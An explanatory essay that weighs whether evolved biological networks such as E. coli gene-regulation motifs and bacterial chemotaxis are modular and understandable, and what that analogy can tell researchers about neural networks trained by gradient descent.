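# Modularity and legibility in evolved organisms, and evolution as an analogy for AI training

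## What is being compared: evolved organisms and trained networks

In biology, modularity is the degree to which an organism, or a network of molecules inside it, divides into parts that work more or less independently. Biologists care about it because it affects how organisms evolve and whether people can understand them piece by piece. An artificial neural network, like an organism, gets its internal structure from a long series of small changes that no engineer plans in detail. AI researchers who want to know what is inside these networks, or how training will turn out, have therefore looked to evolution for hints.

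John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), describes in a 2019 *Book Review* how a synthetic biologist used a computer program to evolve an electronic circuit. The biologist showed it to a colleague in electrical engineering, who refused to analyse it "because it was not designed to be understandable by humans". He thought biology as a whole had the same problem, because random mutation connects parts in whatever way happens to work. In his view, scientists can take organisms apart or simulate them, but have no reason to expect to understand them.

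Wentworth used to agree, about both organisms and deep neural networks. He says he changed his mind largely because of the book under review, a textbook by the systems biologist Uri Alon. Alon grants that cells did not evolve to be understood, but holds that "biological systems contain an inherent simplicity". Biological circuits have to perform functions, and he thinks evolution keeps arriving at the same small set of circuit elements that can perform them.

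These positions conflict less than they seem to. The engineer was looking at the output of a computer program, and the biologist extended the lesson to cells. Alon's evidence comes from cells, so he and the engineer could both be right about what they studied.

### Genes and regulatory networks

A gene is a stretch of DNA that a cell can read to make a product, usually a protein. An organism's genome is all of its DNA. Cells do not read every gene all the time. For example, the gut bacterium *E. coli* makes the proteins for digesting lactose only when lactose is plentiful and glucose, which it prefers, is scarce.

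Much of this switching is done by transcription factors, proteins that raise or lower the rate at which the cell reads a gene. Many of them respond to a particular condition, such as starvation or damaged DNA. Genes also encode the transcription factors, so one factor can regulate another. These interactions form a regulatory network, which can be drawn with a dot for each gene and an arrow wherever the product of one gene affects the reading of another. Such a network can process information. For example, if transcription factors X and Y can each block production of protein Z, the cell makes Z only when both are absent, which an electrical engineer would call a NOR gate. Part of Alon's case rests on network motifs, small wiring patterns that are much more frequent in real networks than in randomised ones.

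### Mutation, selection and drift

Mutations are changes in DNA. They can alter a protein, and they can also add or remove an arrow in the network. Recombination shuffles stretches of DNA from different parents, so mutations from separate lineages can end up in one individual. Selection is the tendency of some variants to become more common because their carriers leave more offspring. The fitness of a type is its expected reproductive success relative to the others in its population. Variants can also spread or disappear by chance. This is called drift, and it matters more in smaller populations.

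Genetic drift gives a more careful argument than the biologist's for expecting tangled systems. *The Constructive Neutral Evolution of Behaviour* (Catherall-Ostler and Dixit, 2025) describes how a system can become more complicated without working any better. Suppose protein B happens to stick to protein A, with no function. A mutation then damages A's shape. Selection would ordinarily remove the mutation, but B happens to hold A in a working shape, so the mutation does no harm and may spread by drift until every member of the population carries it. Now A cannot work without B. Reversing this requires one particular mutation, whereas many possible mutations would add another dependency, so dependencies tend to accumulate.

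The parasite *Trypanosoma brucei* looks like an extreme result of this mechanism. Many of its genetic messages are unusable when first copied, and the cell repairs them with over 1,000 guide molecules and 70 proteins. The repairs only restore what its ancestors' genes encoded directly. Biologists dispute how much of the complexity of cells arose this way, but the mechanism shows that a part of a cell can be there without having improved anything.

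### How training works

A genetic algorithm imitates mutation and selection in software. *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (2025) uses one that scores a population of neural networks on a task and builds the next generation by adding random noise to the weights of the best performers.

A neural network's weights are its adjustable numbers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results, applies a simple function to the sum and passes the answer to the next layer. The loss is a number that measures how wrong the network's final outputs are on the training examples.

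Take the smallest possible case, a network with a single weight $w$ that outputs $wx$. The input is 2, the right answer is 6, and $w$ starts at 1. The output is 2 and the loss, if we use the squared error, is 16. A genetic algorithm would try random variants, say 0.7, 1.2 and 1.5, and keep 1.5 because it scores best. Gradient descent tries no variants. It calculates the slope of the loss $L$ at the current weight and moves the weight downhill:

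$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here $\eta$ is a step size that the programmer chooses. The slope is $2(wx-6)x = -16$, so with $\eta = 0.05$ the weight goes up by 0.8, from 1 to 1.8, and the loss falls to 5.76. Then the computer repeats the step.

Large networks have billions of weights, and training requires a slope for each. Backpropagation computes them all efficiently, in a single backward pass. The computer first runs the network forward and measures the error at the output, then works back towards the input layer by layer using the chain rule of calculus. If the output is $v(wx)$, for example, the slope for the early weight $w$ is the slope at the output multiplied by $v$ and by $x$. In practice, each step uses a random sample of the training data, which is why the training method is called stochastic gradient descent.

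Researchers disagree about whether training a network counts as selection. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) classes stochastic gradient descent as cumulative selection, and answers the objection that its changes are not random by comparing it to domestic breeding, where people also steer the variation. The comparison seems only partly convincing, because a breeder chooses among animals that already exist, while gradient descent computes the change before there is any variant to choose. *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI* (2025) instead locates selection in the random weights that a network starts with. Training amplifies the useful patterns among them and diminishes the rest, but it cannot generate new variation afterwards the way mutation does.

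Brains complicate the comparison further because natural selection shaped the inherited genome, and each brain then learns after birth. Anyone who likens training to "what happened to humans" has to say whether they mean evolution, learning within a lifetime, or both.

### What counts as a module

Biologists widely accept that living systems consist of simpler building blocks, but, as *Modularity of biological systems* acknowledges, they have no clear definition of a building block. Three meanings are relevant here.

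A structural module is a group of parts with many connections to each other and few to the rest of the network. Structural modules are popular largely because a computer can search for them in a wiring diagram. But wiring constrains a network's behaviour without fully determining it. Jaeger and Monk (2021), in *Dynamical modules in metabolism, cell and developmental biology*, point out that even simple networks can usually behave in more than one way, and that adding or removing a single connection may change the whole set of behaviours.

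A functional module is a set of parts that together do one identifiable job, wherever they sit in the diagram. Geneticists find functional modules by breaking genes and sorting them by what goes wrong. This gives a good list of parts, but except in the simplest cases it does not explain how the parts produce the result.

A dynamical module, the least familiar kind, is a subset of the network that produces one distinct behaviour over time, such as a steady oscillation or a switch that holds its state. It may share parts with other such subsets. *Modularity, criticality, and evolvability of a developmental gene regulatory network* (Verd, Monk and Jaeger, 2019) cites a computer search for gene networks capable of two different behaviours. The networks it found ranged from those with a separate subcircuit for each behaviour to those that used exactly the same genes and connections for both, with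 most somewhere in between. A search for clusters in the wiring would miss much of the organisation in such networks, so the claim that a network is not modular means little unless it specifies which kind of module is absent.

### The modularity score Q

For structural modules there is a standard measure, which Newman and Girvan, in *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks*, proposed. Divide the network into groups. Count the share of connections that fall inside groups, and subtract the share that would fall inside them if the connections ignored the grouping:

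$$Q = \sum_i \left(e_{ii} - a_i^2\right)$$

In this formula, $e_{ii}$ is the fraction of all connections that lie within group $i$, and $a_i$ is the fraction of all connection ends that belong to that group.

Consider two triangles joined by one edge. There are seven edges and so fourteen ends. If each triangle is a group, each contains 3 of the 7 edges and 7 of the 14 ends. So

$$Q = 2\left(\tfrac{3}{7} - \tfrac{1}{4}\right) = \tfrac{5}{14} \approx 0.36$$

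Putting all six points in one group gives a score of exactly 0. Moving one end of the bridge into the other triangle's group lowers the score to about 0.12. The natural division scores highest, and researchers usually report the Q of the best division they can find. Newman and Girvan put the typical range for networks with real community structure at about 0.3 to 0.7.

*Quality functions in community detection* (2007) shows that the best available Q usually rises with the size of the network, and that even random networks can have a very high Q, because a search over enough divisions will find one that scores well by chance. A Q of 0.4 is therefore weak evidence of modularity until it is compared with the best Q of random networks of the same size.

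### Modular is not the same as legible

A system is legible if a person can explain and predict its behaviour from an account much shorter than a full simulation. It is tempting to treat this as another word for modular, but the two come apart. Join two hopeless tangles of equal size by a single wire and Q will be nearly 0.5, with nobody any the wiser about either half. Conversely, the molecules of a gas in a box form no lasting groups at all, yet a one-line law predicts the pressure. (It will not predict the path of any one molecule. Legibility depends on which behaviour you are asking about.)

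Inspection may not reveal how a system works, even if the system is both modular and legible. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers that engineers understand completely. They had its full wiring diagram and could simulate all 3,510 transistors. They removed transistors one at a time and checked whether the chip could still boot each of three video games. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing some of the others stopped only one game, but the transistors carry out elementary operations like addition, so it would be wrong to call one a "Donkey Kong transistor". The chip contains registers and adders, but neither the wiring diagram nor the removals led to an account in those terms.

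Legibility can also be measured, at least in a toy case. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Running one of these networks on every possible input takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations and shows that it is right 99.92% of the time on average. The researchers then worked out that the networks give more attention to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. A proof that uses part of this understanding needs only about 34 million operations and guarantees 95% accuracy. A proof shortened to 2 million operations guarantees only 70%. The guarantee is weaker partly because the weights contain a residue that looks like noise, and a proof has to allow for the worst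 effect it could have. Legibility therefore comes in degrees, and for these networks shorter proofs generally gave weaker guarantees.

### When an analogy supports a conclusion

We need an argument from analogy to learn anything about neural networks from whether cells are modular or legible. Philosophers have worked out some standards for such arguments. In 1966 Mary Hesse, using terms that go back to John Maynard Keynes, sorted the features of the two things being compared into known similarities, known differences, and features of one that nobody has yet checked in the other. Someone arguing by analogy predicts that the two things will also share one of the unchecked features.

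Counting likenesses is a poor way to judge the prediction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) recounts how Thomas Reid argued in 1785 that other planets might hold life because, like Earth, they orbit the sun, turn on an axis and in some cases have moons. Those likenesses are real, but Reid did not show that they have much to do with life. Galileo, by contrast, inferred mountains on the moon from points of light just ahead of the advancing sunlight. On Earth, peaks catch the sun before the ground around them, and nothing about the moon prevents the same from happening there.

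Hesse required a causal link between the known similarities and the predicted feature. That is probably too strict, because Benjamin Franklin guessed that metal points would attract lightning from the dozen properties it shared with laboratory electricity, without a causal account connecting those properties to the attraction. Paul Bartha's 2010 version allows other kinds of link, such as a mathematical proof or a functional relationship. It still requires a clear connection, in the familiar case, between the shared features and the predicted one, and a reason to think the same connection could hold in the new case, with no critical difference that would break it.

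The synthetic biologist's inference shows how hard this requirement is to meet. His evolved circuit and a living cell both came from random variation followed by selection. If that alone made the circuit unreadable, we should expect cells to be unreadable too. But perhaps the circuit was unreadable because its task never changed, or because selection didn't penalize extra wires. In that case, the inference holds only to the extent that cells evolved under similar conditions. The same requirement applies to the argument that human desires diverged from reproductive success, and that an AI's goals may therefore diverge from whatever its training rewarded.

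The comparison raises two questions, and answering one does not settle the other. The first is whether systems built by natural selection divide into modules, of any of the three kinds, that people can understand. The second is whether evolution having produced some feature, in a cell or in a human mind, gives us any reason to expect the same feature in a network trained by gradient descent.

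## Gene regulation in E. coli: small circuits that recur

Alon's case for simplicity in cells starts with *E. coli*, which has about 4,500 proteins and some 300 transcription factors. His textbook uses a partial map of the regulatory network, with 424 nodes and 519 arrows. Each node is an operon, a gene or a run of neighbouring genes that the cell transcribes as one unit.

Wentworth's *Book Review* cites the book's count of 40 transcription factors that regulate their own genes, compared with 1.2 ± 1.1 in a random network. It also cites 42 feed-forward loops, in which X regulates Y and both regulate Z, compared with 1.7 ± 1.3 in a random network. These differences are very large, but their size depends on which kind of random network is used for comparison.

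### Counting motifs

The simplest kind keeps only the total number of nodes, $N$, and of links, $E$, and lets each link start and end anywhere. A link then has a one-in-$N$ chance of ending where it began, so we should expect $E/N = 519/424 \approx 1.2$ self-regulating genes. For feed-forward loops, the chance that one given gene regulates another is about $E/N^2$. There are about $N^3$ ways to assign genes to the roles of X, Y and Z, and each needs three links, so the expected number of loops is

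$$N^3\left(\frac{E}{N^2}\right)^3 = \left(\frac{E}{N}\right)^3 \approx 1.8$$

which is close to the book's figure.

In a real cell, though, a few transcription factors regulate many genes. Suppose one factor regulates 70 operons and another regulates 30. In a network of 424 operons, they will share about five targets by chance, and a single link between the two factors then creates about five feed-forward loops. A network with such hubs will therefore have many of these loops even if its connections are otherwise random.

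Shen-Orr, Milo and colleagues (2002), in *Network motifs in the transcriptional regulation network of Escherichia coli*, therefore used a stricter comparison, with randomized networks in which every operon keeps its original number of incoming and outgoing links. *Analysis of feedforward loops*, a chapter of the online course biocircuits, describes the procedure as cutting every arrow in half, then tying each loose front end to a randomly chosen back end. The researchers made 1,000 such networks and counted the patterns in each.

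*Network Motifs* (Milo and colleagues, 2002), a follow-up from the same group, lists 40 feed-forward loops in the map and 7 ± 3 in the randomised versions. The excess is still large, at about sixfold, but smaller than the 25-fold excess implied by the book's figures. The group checked all 13 ways of connecting three nodes and all 199 ways of connecting four. Only two patterns appeared significantly more often than in the randomised versions: the feed-forward loop and the bi-fan, in which two factors both regulate the same two operons. Yeast has the same two motifs.

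The stricter comparison also weakens one piece of Wentworth's evidence that bacterial networks are not random, which is that they have almost no feedback loops apart from self-regulation. Shen-Orr and colleagues found that over 80% of their randomised networks had no such loops either. They add that *E. coli* has many feedback loops that act after transcription, so a map of transcription leaves them out.

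The evidence for an excess of self-regulation is stronger. The 2002 paper reports 58 self-regulating factors out of 116, while the book reports 40. The paper starts from 577 links, and subtracting those 58 leaves 519, the book's total, so that total probably excludes self-regulation. Either count is far above the one or two expected by chance.

Konagurthu and Lesk (2008), in *On the origin of distribution patterns of motifs in biological networks*, reanalysed the same *E. coli* data and agreed that it contains 40 feed-forward loops. But their randomised networks averaged 24.1 ± 12.3, which would make 40 unremarkable. A second method of randomising gave similar results.

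| Pattern | Real map | Random networks | What the random networks keep | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-regulation | 40 | 1.2 ± 1.1 | totals only | Alon's book |
| Feed-forward loop | 42 | 1.7 ± 1.3 | totals only | Alon's book |
| Feed-forward loop | 40 | 7 ± 3 | each operon's links | Milo and colleagues |
| Feed-forward loop | 40 | 24.1 ± 12.3 | each operon's links | Konagurthu and Lesk |
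| Bi-fan | 203 | 47 ± 12 | each operon's links, and the three-node patterns | Milo and colleagues |

Self-regulation may explain part of the gap between 7 and 24. Konagurthu and Lesk count 577 links, including 58 self-links, whereas Milo and colleagues list 519. Reconnecting the ends of self-links at random usually produces links between different operons, so more links will run from one transcription factor to another. Every feed-forward loop needs such a link, so the random networks would contain more loops. If this is the cause, 7 is the better estimate, because self-regulation contributes nothing to the real cell's feed-forward loops.

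Work on newer data mostly supports the original finding. By 2006 Alon's group was using a larger map with 138 feed-forward loops in *E. coli*. Gorochowski, Grierson and di Bernardo (2018), in *Organization of feed-forward loop motifs reveals architectural principles*, found a significant excess in *E. coli* and in every other network they tried, from yeast genes to air traffic control. *Generation of Realistic Gene Regulatory Networks by Enriching for Feed-Forward Loops* (2022) reports that the feed-forward loop was the only over-represented three-node pattern in database networks for *E. coli*, yeast, mouse and human. The map is still changing. According to *Large-Scale Functional Analysis of CRP-Mediated Feed-Forward Loops* (2018), databases by then listed 201 transcription factors for *E. coli*, and Bajpe, Shin and colleagues (2026) have since published another map in *The transcriptional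 regulatory network of the Escherichia coli MG1655 reference strain*. Shen-Orr and colleagues partly anticipated such changes by showing that their motifs stayed significant when they removed or rearranged a quarter of the links.

A feed-forward loop is coherent if the direct effect of X on Z has the same sign as its indirect effect through Y, and incoherent if the signs differ. In the 2002 data, 34 of the 40 loops (85%) were coherent, which the researchers took as a hint of functional design. In the later figures that biocircuits reproduces, only about 55% of *E. coli* loops are coherent. One coherent type accounts for 46% of all loops, and one incoherent type for 37%.

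### What a coherent feed-forward loop does

In the commonest coherent loop, X activates Y, and X and Y both activate Z. Suppose the cell makes Z only when X and Y are both active, which engineers call AND logic. A signal switches X on at time 0. The cell then makes Y at a constant rate $b$ and loses it at a rate proportional to how much there is, partly by breaking it down and partly because growth dilutes it:

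$$\frac{dY}{dt} = b - aY$$

Y stops rising when production equals loss, at the steady level $Y_{st} = b/a$. If there was no Y at the start, its level at time $t$ is

$$Y(t) = Y_{st}\left(1 - e^{-at}\right)$$

Let $K$ be the amount of Y that it takes to activate Z, and treat the threshold as sharp. Then Z follows

$$\frac{dZ}{dt} = \begin{cases} b_Z - a_Z Z & \text{if X is active and } Y > K \\ -a_Z Z & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

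where $b_Z$ and $a_Z$ are the production and removal rates of Z. Nothing happens to Z until Y reaches $K$. To find out when that is, set $Y(T) = K$, which gives $e^{-aT} = 1 - K/Y_{st}$, and so

$$T = \frac{1}{a}\ln\left[\frac{1}{1 - K/Y_{st}}\right]$$

If the threshold $K$ is half the steady level $Y_{st}$, the delay is $\ln 2/a$, which is also the half-life of Y, because Y decays as $e^{-at}$ once production stops. A threshold at 10% of the steady level gives a delay of 0.15 half-lives, and one at 90% gives 3.3. If $K$ is above $Y_{st}$, Z never turns on.

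An isolated signal shorter than $T$ therefore has no effect on Z. If Y has a half-life of one hour and the threshold is half the steady level, a 30-minute signal brings Y to 29% of its steady level, and then Y decays again. Repeated short pulses can still activate Z, because Y left over from one pulse adds to the Y made during the next. With 10-minute gaps between 30-minute pulses, the second pulse takes Y to 48% and the third takes it over the threshold.

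Switching off is different. AND logic needs both factors, so production of Z stops the moment X becomes inactive, however much Y is still around. (The Z that already exists takes time to disappear, but that is true of any protein.)

The direct link from X to Z lets the cell stop making Z as soon as X turns off. In a simple chain, where X activates Y and Y alone activates Z, brief signals would also fail to turn on Z. But after X turned off, the cell would keep making Z until Y had decayed to the threshold, which takes $\frac{1}{a}\ln(Y_{st}/K)$, or another half-life in our example. Shen-Orr and colleagues suggest that the loop's slow start and fast stop are useful for decisions based on a fluctuating signal. A cell wastes resources if it makes enzymes for a food that is about to run out or is already gone.

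### The arabinose experiment

In *The coherent feedforward loop serves as a sign-sensitive delay element* (2003), Mangan, Zaslaver and Alon tested this idealised mathematical model in living bacteria, using the genes that let *E. coli* digest the sugar arabinose. X is CRP, a transcription factor that controls many sugar genes. It becomes active when the small molecule cAMP is plentiful, which happens when glucose runs out. Y is AraC, which responds to arabinose, and CRP activates the gene for AraC. The cell makes the digestive enzymes only when both factors are active.

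The researchers used a gene for a fluorescent protein as a reporter, so that cells glowed as they switched on the arabinose genes. They abruptly added or removed cAMP and tracked the glow over time. For comparison, they used the lactose genes, which CRP regulates together with another factor. CRP does not regulate that factor, so the lactose system has two inputs but no loop.

According to Alon's textbook, the arabinose genes turned on about 20 minutes later than the lactose genes after cAMP appeared, but there was no such lag when cAMP disappeared. The book also reports that stray bursts of cAMP last about as long when bacteria move between growth conditions, so a 20-minute delay would be about right for filtering them out.

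This is good evidence that a natural feed-forward loop behaves as the equations predict, but weaker evidence that the loop causes this behavior, because the arabinose and lactose systems also differ in other ways. For example, AraC activates its target, while the corresponding lactose factor represses its target. Removing only the link from CRP to AraC would be a stricter test.

### Negative self-regulation

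About 70% of the self-regulating factors in the map repress their own genes. The simplest benefit is that the protein reaches its steady level faster. Without self-regulation, a protein reaches half its steady level after one half-life, $\ln 2/a$, whatever its production rate, because a higher rate also raises the final level.

A self-repressing gene can make its protein quickly at first and then cut production. Suppose a cell makes the protein at five times the rate needed to sustain the desired level, and production shuts down sharply once the protein reaches that level. The protein reaches half the desired level after about $0.105/a$, while an ordinary gene takes $0.69/a$, more than six times as long. The final level depends mainly on the threshold for repression, so random variation in the production rate affects it less.

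### Does the wiring determine the behaviour?

The derivation above assumed AND logic. With OR logic, either X or Y is enough to activate Z, and the behaviour reverses. The cell starts making Z as soon as X turns on, but when X turns off, it keeps making Z until Y has decayed below the threshold. The diagram has the same three arrows in both cases.

Ingram, Stumpf and Stark (2006), in *Network motifs*, turned this sort of observation into a general criticism. They found several versions of the bi-fan, which is even more common than the feed-forward loop, in yeast, with different combinations of activation and repression. They modelled each version with about 30 equations, covering the steps from a transcription factor binding to DNA to the finished protein, and applied steady signals, hour-long pulses, and pulses that reached one input after the other.

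The bi-fan had no characteristic behaviour. One version passed its inputs directly to its outputs. Another behaved as an AND gate, but when the researchers kept the same arrows and signs and changed how the two factors combine at the gene, it behaved as an OR gate. They concluded that a list of motifs offers little insight into function without measurements of rates and binding, and such measurements are hard to get for a whole network.

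Motifs also affect each other. *Network hypermotifs in biological systems* (2026) reviews models in which one gene of a feed-forward loop also regulates itself, a combination that often occurs in *E. coli* at the intermediate gene, Y. Self-regulation can make the final output depend on the input's starting level. An incoherent loop normally produces a brief pulse of Z, but if Y regulates itself and the input starts low, the loop can instead produce a delayed but lasting rise in Z. Gorochowski and colleagues cite simulations by Burda and colleagues in which gene networks evolved to perform set functions. Each motif had its own job when the function was simple, but the motifs could be understood only as parts of the whole network when the function was complex.

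In *Form and function in gene regulatory networks*, Ahnert and Fink (2016) reply that wiring does constrain behaviour if one asks a more general question. They treated each gene as either on or off, which gives a three-gene circuit eight possible states. They then recorded which states each of the 104 distinct three-gene circuits ends up in under every possible rule for combining the inputs.

The feed-forward loop allows 128 sets of rules, and under each of them it settles into a single final state, regardless of where it starts. A three-gene feedback loop, in which X regulates Y, Y regulates Z and Z regulates X, may stop in one of several states or cycle forever, depending on the rules and the starting point. Its cycles last two, three or six steps. Ahnert and Fink also compared these properties with motif counts in four real networks and found that patterns with more varied dynamics tend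 to be rarer, with correlations around −0.8.

This regularity is real, but it doesn't justify inferring a circuit's function from its diagram. The result for the feed-forward loop follows from the loop having no feedback, so X settles first, then Y, then Z. The result doesn't show whether Z starts late or stops late, because a model with only on and off states has no thresholds or half-lives. Also, none of the four networks comes from *E. coli*. They come from fruit fly and sea urchin development, mammalian cell signalling and a worm's nervous system.

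So Ingram and colleagues seem right about the step that matters most for reading a map. But their criticism does not apply to the arabinose case, where biologists knew the logic at the gene and measured the response. There the motif suggested a hypothesis, and biologists needed other information to make it precise enough to test.

### Could motifs be by-products of mutation?

Even if a feed-forward loop is useful, that may not be why it is common. Mutation produces some patterns more often than others, and gene duplication in particular can generate motifs easily.

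If a transcription factor regulates both itself and a gene Z, and a mutation duplicates the factor's gene, each copy regulates itself, the other copy and Z. Losing one of the two links between the copies leaves a circuit that includes a feed-forward loop. Duplicating Z in an existing feed-forward loop immediately creates a second one, and duplicating any gene with two regulators creates a bi-fan.

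Otto Cordero and Paulien Hogeweg simulated this kind of process in 2006. Their simulation duplicated and deleted genes and added and removed binding sites, without any selection for what feed-forward loops do, and the loops still became over-represented. Michael Lynch argued more broadly in 2007 that mutation, recombination and genetic drift can readily produce many of the features that biologists find in regulatory networks, so the features alone are not evidence of adaptation.

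Wang and Zhang (2007), in *In Search of the Biological Significance of Modular Structures in Protein Networks*, found a parallel problem with structural modules. They studied binding between yeast proteins, excluding links inferred only from membership of the same protein complex. Judged by its modularity score Q, the network was clearly modular. It scored about 0.65, compared with 0.58 for randomised versions, a difference of 27 standard deviations.

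But the modules did not correspond well to functions. Only 7 of the 22 had an unusually high concentration of proteins from any one functional category, and whether two proteins shared a function was almost no help in predicting whether they shared a module. The modules were also no more similar to the fruit fly's than chance would predict. Wang and Zhang then simulated a network that grew by gene duplication, with no selection for modularity, and it too became more modular than its randomised versions. These results show that a pattern can be far stronger than chance predicts without having much function. But they concern protein contacts in yeast, so they don't show that *E. coli*'s feed-forward loops are by-products.

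The main reply to the by-product view is convergent evolution. If duplication had copied a few ancestral circuits many times over, genes in matching positions in those copies should be related and have similar DNA sequences. Gavin Conant and Andreas Wagner looked for such similarities in *E. coli* and yeast in 2003. They concluded that several kinds of circuit, including the feed-forward loop, had mostly evolved independently, and they took this as a sign of good design.

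That rules out the copying of whole circuits, but not everything Cordero and Hogeweg proposed. Binding sites are short, and mutation creates and destroys them easily, so unrelated genes can form a loop one link at a time. Hubs, the factors that regulate many genes, make this more likely. Camas and Poyatos, seeking to reconcile the two views for *E. coli*, found that a factor's tendency to form feed-forward loops depends on how many genes it regulates. Gorochowski and colleagues found the loops clustered under shared regulators such as CRP, which works through many specialised factors, each with only a few targets.

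The bunching weakens the evidence that the loops arose independently. Shen-Orr and colleagues count 40 loops because they count each operon in position Z separately, but these belong to 22 systems with only 10 different factors in position X. In the largest yeast network that Konagurthu and Lesk studied, 961 of the 997 loops share a link from X to Y with at least one other loop, and they form 114 clusters. If selection favoured a link between two factors for a reason unrelated to the loops, that one link could produce dozens of them.

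Kun Xiong, Joanna Masel and colleagues tested the adaptive explanation more directly in 2019. They simulated the evolution of gene networks with realistic delays, random noise in gene expression, and mutations that often create weak binding sites. Working feed-forward loops evolved readily when selection favoured networks that ignored short, misleading signals, but not in control runs without that selection. Their mutation model was therefore not enough on its own to produce the loops.

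The simulations also produced a four-gene "diamond", in which one factor regulates two others and both regulate the target. It too filters out brief signals if one of the middle genes responds quickly and the other slowly. When the only noise came from inside the cell, the diamond evolved and the feed-forward loop did not. So selection can produce feed-forward loops for the reason Alon gives, but the same selection can also produce diamonds. This somewhat weakens his claim that evolution returns to the same few elements.

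This result is compatible with Cordero and Hogeweg's, because the two models differ in their assumptions about mutation and in what they count. A loop can exist as a pattern of links without the strengths and timing it needs to filter anything. It is plausible that mutation supplied many such loops and that selection adjusted or preserved some of them.

### What over-representation can establish

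A motif count compares a real network with random ones that share some of its features. A large difference means that something other than those features shaped the real network. This conclusion is fairly secure for feed-forward loops in *E. coli*, despite Konagurthu and Lesk's result. The count does not show whether the cause was selection for filtering, a bias in mutation, or selection for an arrangement like CRP's that produces loops as a by-product.

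Milo and colleagues acknowledge that a pattern could matter to the cell without being common enough to qualify as a motif. A motif is also not necessarily a module in the structural sense. For example, CRP belongs to the arabinose loop, but most of its links are outside that loop.

A motif's origin matters less to someone trying to understand the cell, because working out one AND loop makes the next easier to work out, whether selection or duplication put it there. Shen-Orr and colleagues used this to redraw the whole map with symbols for three recurring structures: the feed-forward loop; the single-input module, in which one factor alone controls a group of operons; and the dense overlapping regulon, in which several factors control overlapping sets of operons. The single-input module is easy to follow. In one example, a single factor controls five operons for making the amino acid arginine,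 and nothing else in the map regulates them.

But over 70% of the operons connect to just six dense overlapping regulons. Each operon in these groups typically has its own combination of regulators, and the researchers say that understanding what a whole group computes requires knowing how each operon combines its inputs. For most of the network, then, the redrawn map shows how the operons are grouped, but biologists still have to work out the logic operon by operon.

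## How bacteria sense chemical change: one function, few possible designs

The researchers who counted motifs started from a wiring diagram and looked for recurring patterns. Biologists can also start from a job a cell has to do and work out which circuits could do it. If very few can, biologists have a good idea of what to look for inside the cell. The best-studied example is chemotaxis, in which bacteria swim towards useful chemicals and away from harmful ones.

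### How *E. coli* swims towards food

*E. coli* swims in runs of about a second. Its motors spin its flagella counter-clockwise during a run, but now and then a few motors switch to clockwise. The flagella then separate, and the cell tumbles for about 0.1 seconds before setting off in a random new direction.

The cell is too small to compare concentrations at its two ends, so it detects whether the concentration rises or falls as it swims. When the concentration of an attractant such as the amino acid aspartate rises, the cell tumbles less often. Runs towards higher concentrations therefore last longer, and the cell drifts towards the source.

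Biocircuits' *Exact adaptation in the chemotaxis pathway* reports that bacteria can sense changes in attractant across five orders of magnitude of background concentration. After a lasting rise in attractant, the tumbling rate drops and then returns over several minutes to its old value, which biologists call exact adaptation. If the tumbling rate depended on the amount of attractant, such a wide range would be impossible, because a cell in a rich patch would almost never tumble and could not tumble any less when conditions improved further.

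The signal has to return quite close to its resting level. Kollmann, Løvdok and colleagues (2005), in *Design principles of a bacterial signalling network*, estimate that if the signal reaching the motor strays more than about a third from its best level, the cell mostly tumbles or mostly swims straight. If the resting signal fell by just 10% with each tenfold rise in attractant, it would fall by 41% over five such rises, which is more than the motor tolerates.

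### From the receptor to the motor

Proteins that the cell has already made pass the signal along by attaching and removing small chemical groups, so the cell does not need to switch any genes on or off for this.

Receptors in the cell's membrane bind the attractant. Inside the cell, each receptor forms a complex with an enzyme called CheA, and the complex flips between an active and an inactive state. When the complex is active, CheA passes phosphate groups to a small protein, CheY. CheY with a phosphate attached drifts to the motors and makes them turn clockwise, which causes a tumble. Another protein, CheZ, removes the phosphate. Attractant makes the complex less likely to be active, so less CheY carries phosphate and the cell tumbles less.

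Two more enzymes, both slower, provide the adaptation. CheR adds methyl groups to the receptors and CheB removes them. A receptor with more methyl groups is more likely to be active, so extra methyl groups can offset the effect of the attractant. The puzzle is how the cell adds exactly the right number at any concentration of attractant.

### Why activity returns to the same level

Barkai and Leibler (1997), in *Robustness in simple biochemical networks*, showed that it is enough to assume that CheR adds methyl groups at a constant rate and that CheB removes them only from active receptors. The first assumption is plausible because *E. coli* has only about one CheR molecule for every twenty receptor complexes, so CheR rarely runs out of receptors to methylate.

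Their simplest version has one methyl site per receptor, and only methylated receptors can be active. Let $M$ be the number of methylated receptors and $p$ the fraction of them that are active, which falls as the attractant concentration $L$ rises. The number of active receptors is then $A = p(L)M$, and

$$\frac{dM}{dt} = V_R - V_B\frac{A}{K + A}$$

Here $V_R$ is the constant rate at which CheR adds methyl groups, $V_B$ is the top speed of CheB, and $K$ is the number of active receptors at which CheB works at half that speed. Activity is steady when addition equals removal. Setting the right-hand side to zero gives

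$$A_{st} = K\frac{V_R}{V_B - V_R}$$

provided that $V_R$ is smaller than $V_B$. The attractant concentration does not appear in this formula. It affects how many receptors carry a methyl group, but not how many are active once the cell has adapted.

For example, if $K = 1{,}000$, $V_R = 10$ per second and $V_B = 30$ per second, then $A_{st} = 500$. Half of the methylated receptors are active until attractant arrives and cuts that fraction to a quarter.

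| Time | Methylated | Active | Added per second | Removed per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attractant | 1,000 | 500 | 10 | 10 |
| Just after | 1,000 | 250 | 10 | 6 |
| 3 minutes | 1,500 | 375 | 10 | 8.2 |
| 7 minutes | 1,800 | 450 | 10 | 9.3 |
| Eventually | 2,000 | 500 | 10 | 10 |

Methyl groups build up for as long as activity is below 500, and the build-up stops only at 500. Engineers call this integral feedback, because the methylation level is a running total, or integral, of past errors:

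$$M(t) = M(0) + \int_0^t \left[V_R - V_B\frac{A}{K + A}\right]dt'$$

The bracket is positive when activity is too low, negative when it is too high, and zero at $A_{st}$. In the example, the total comes to 1,000 extra methyl groups, which stay in place after the error is gone. A controller that responded only to the current error would lose its correction as the error disappeared, so it would have to settle with some error left.

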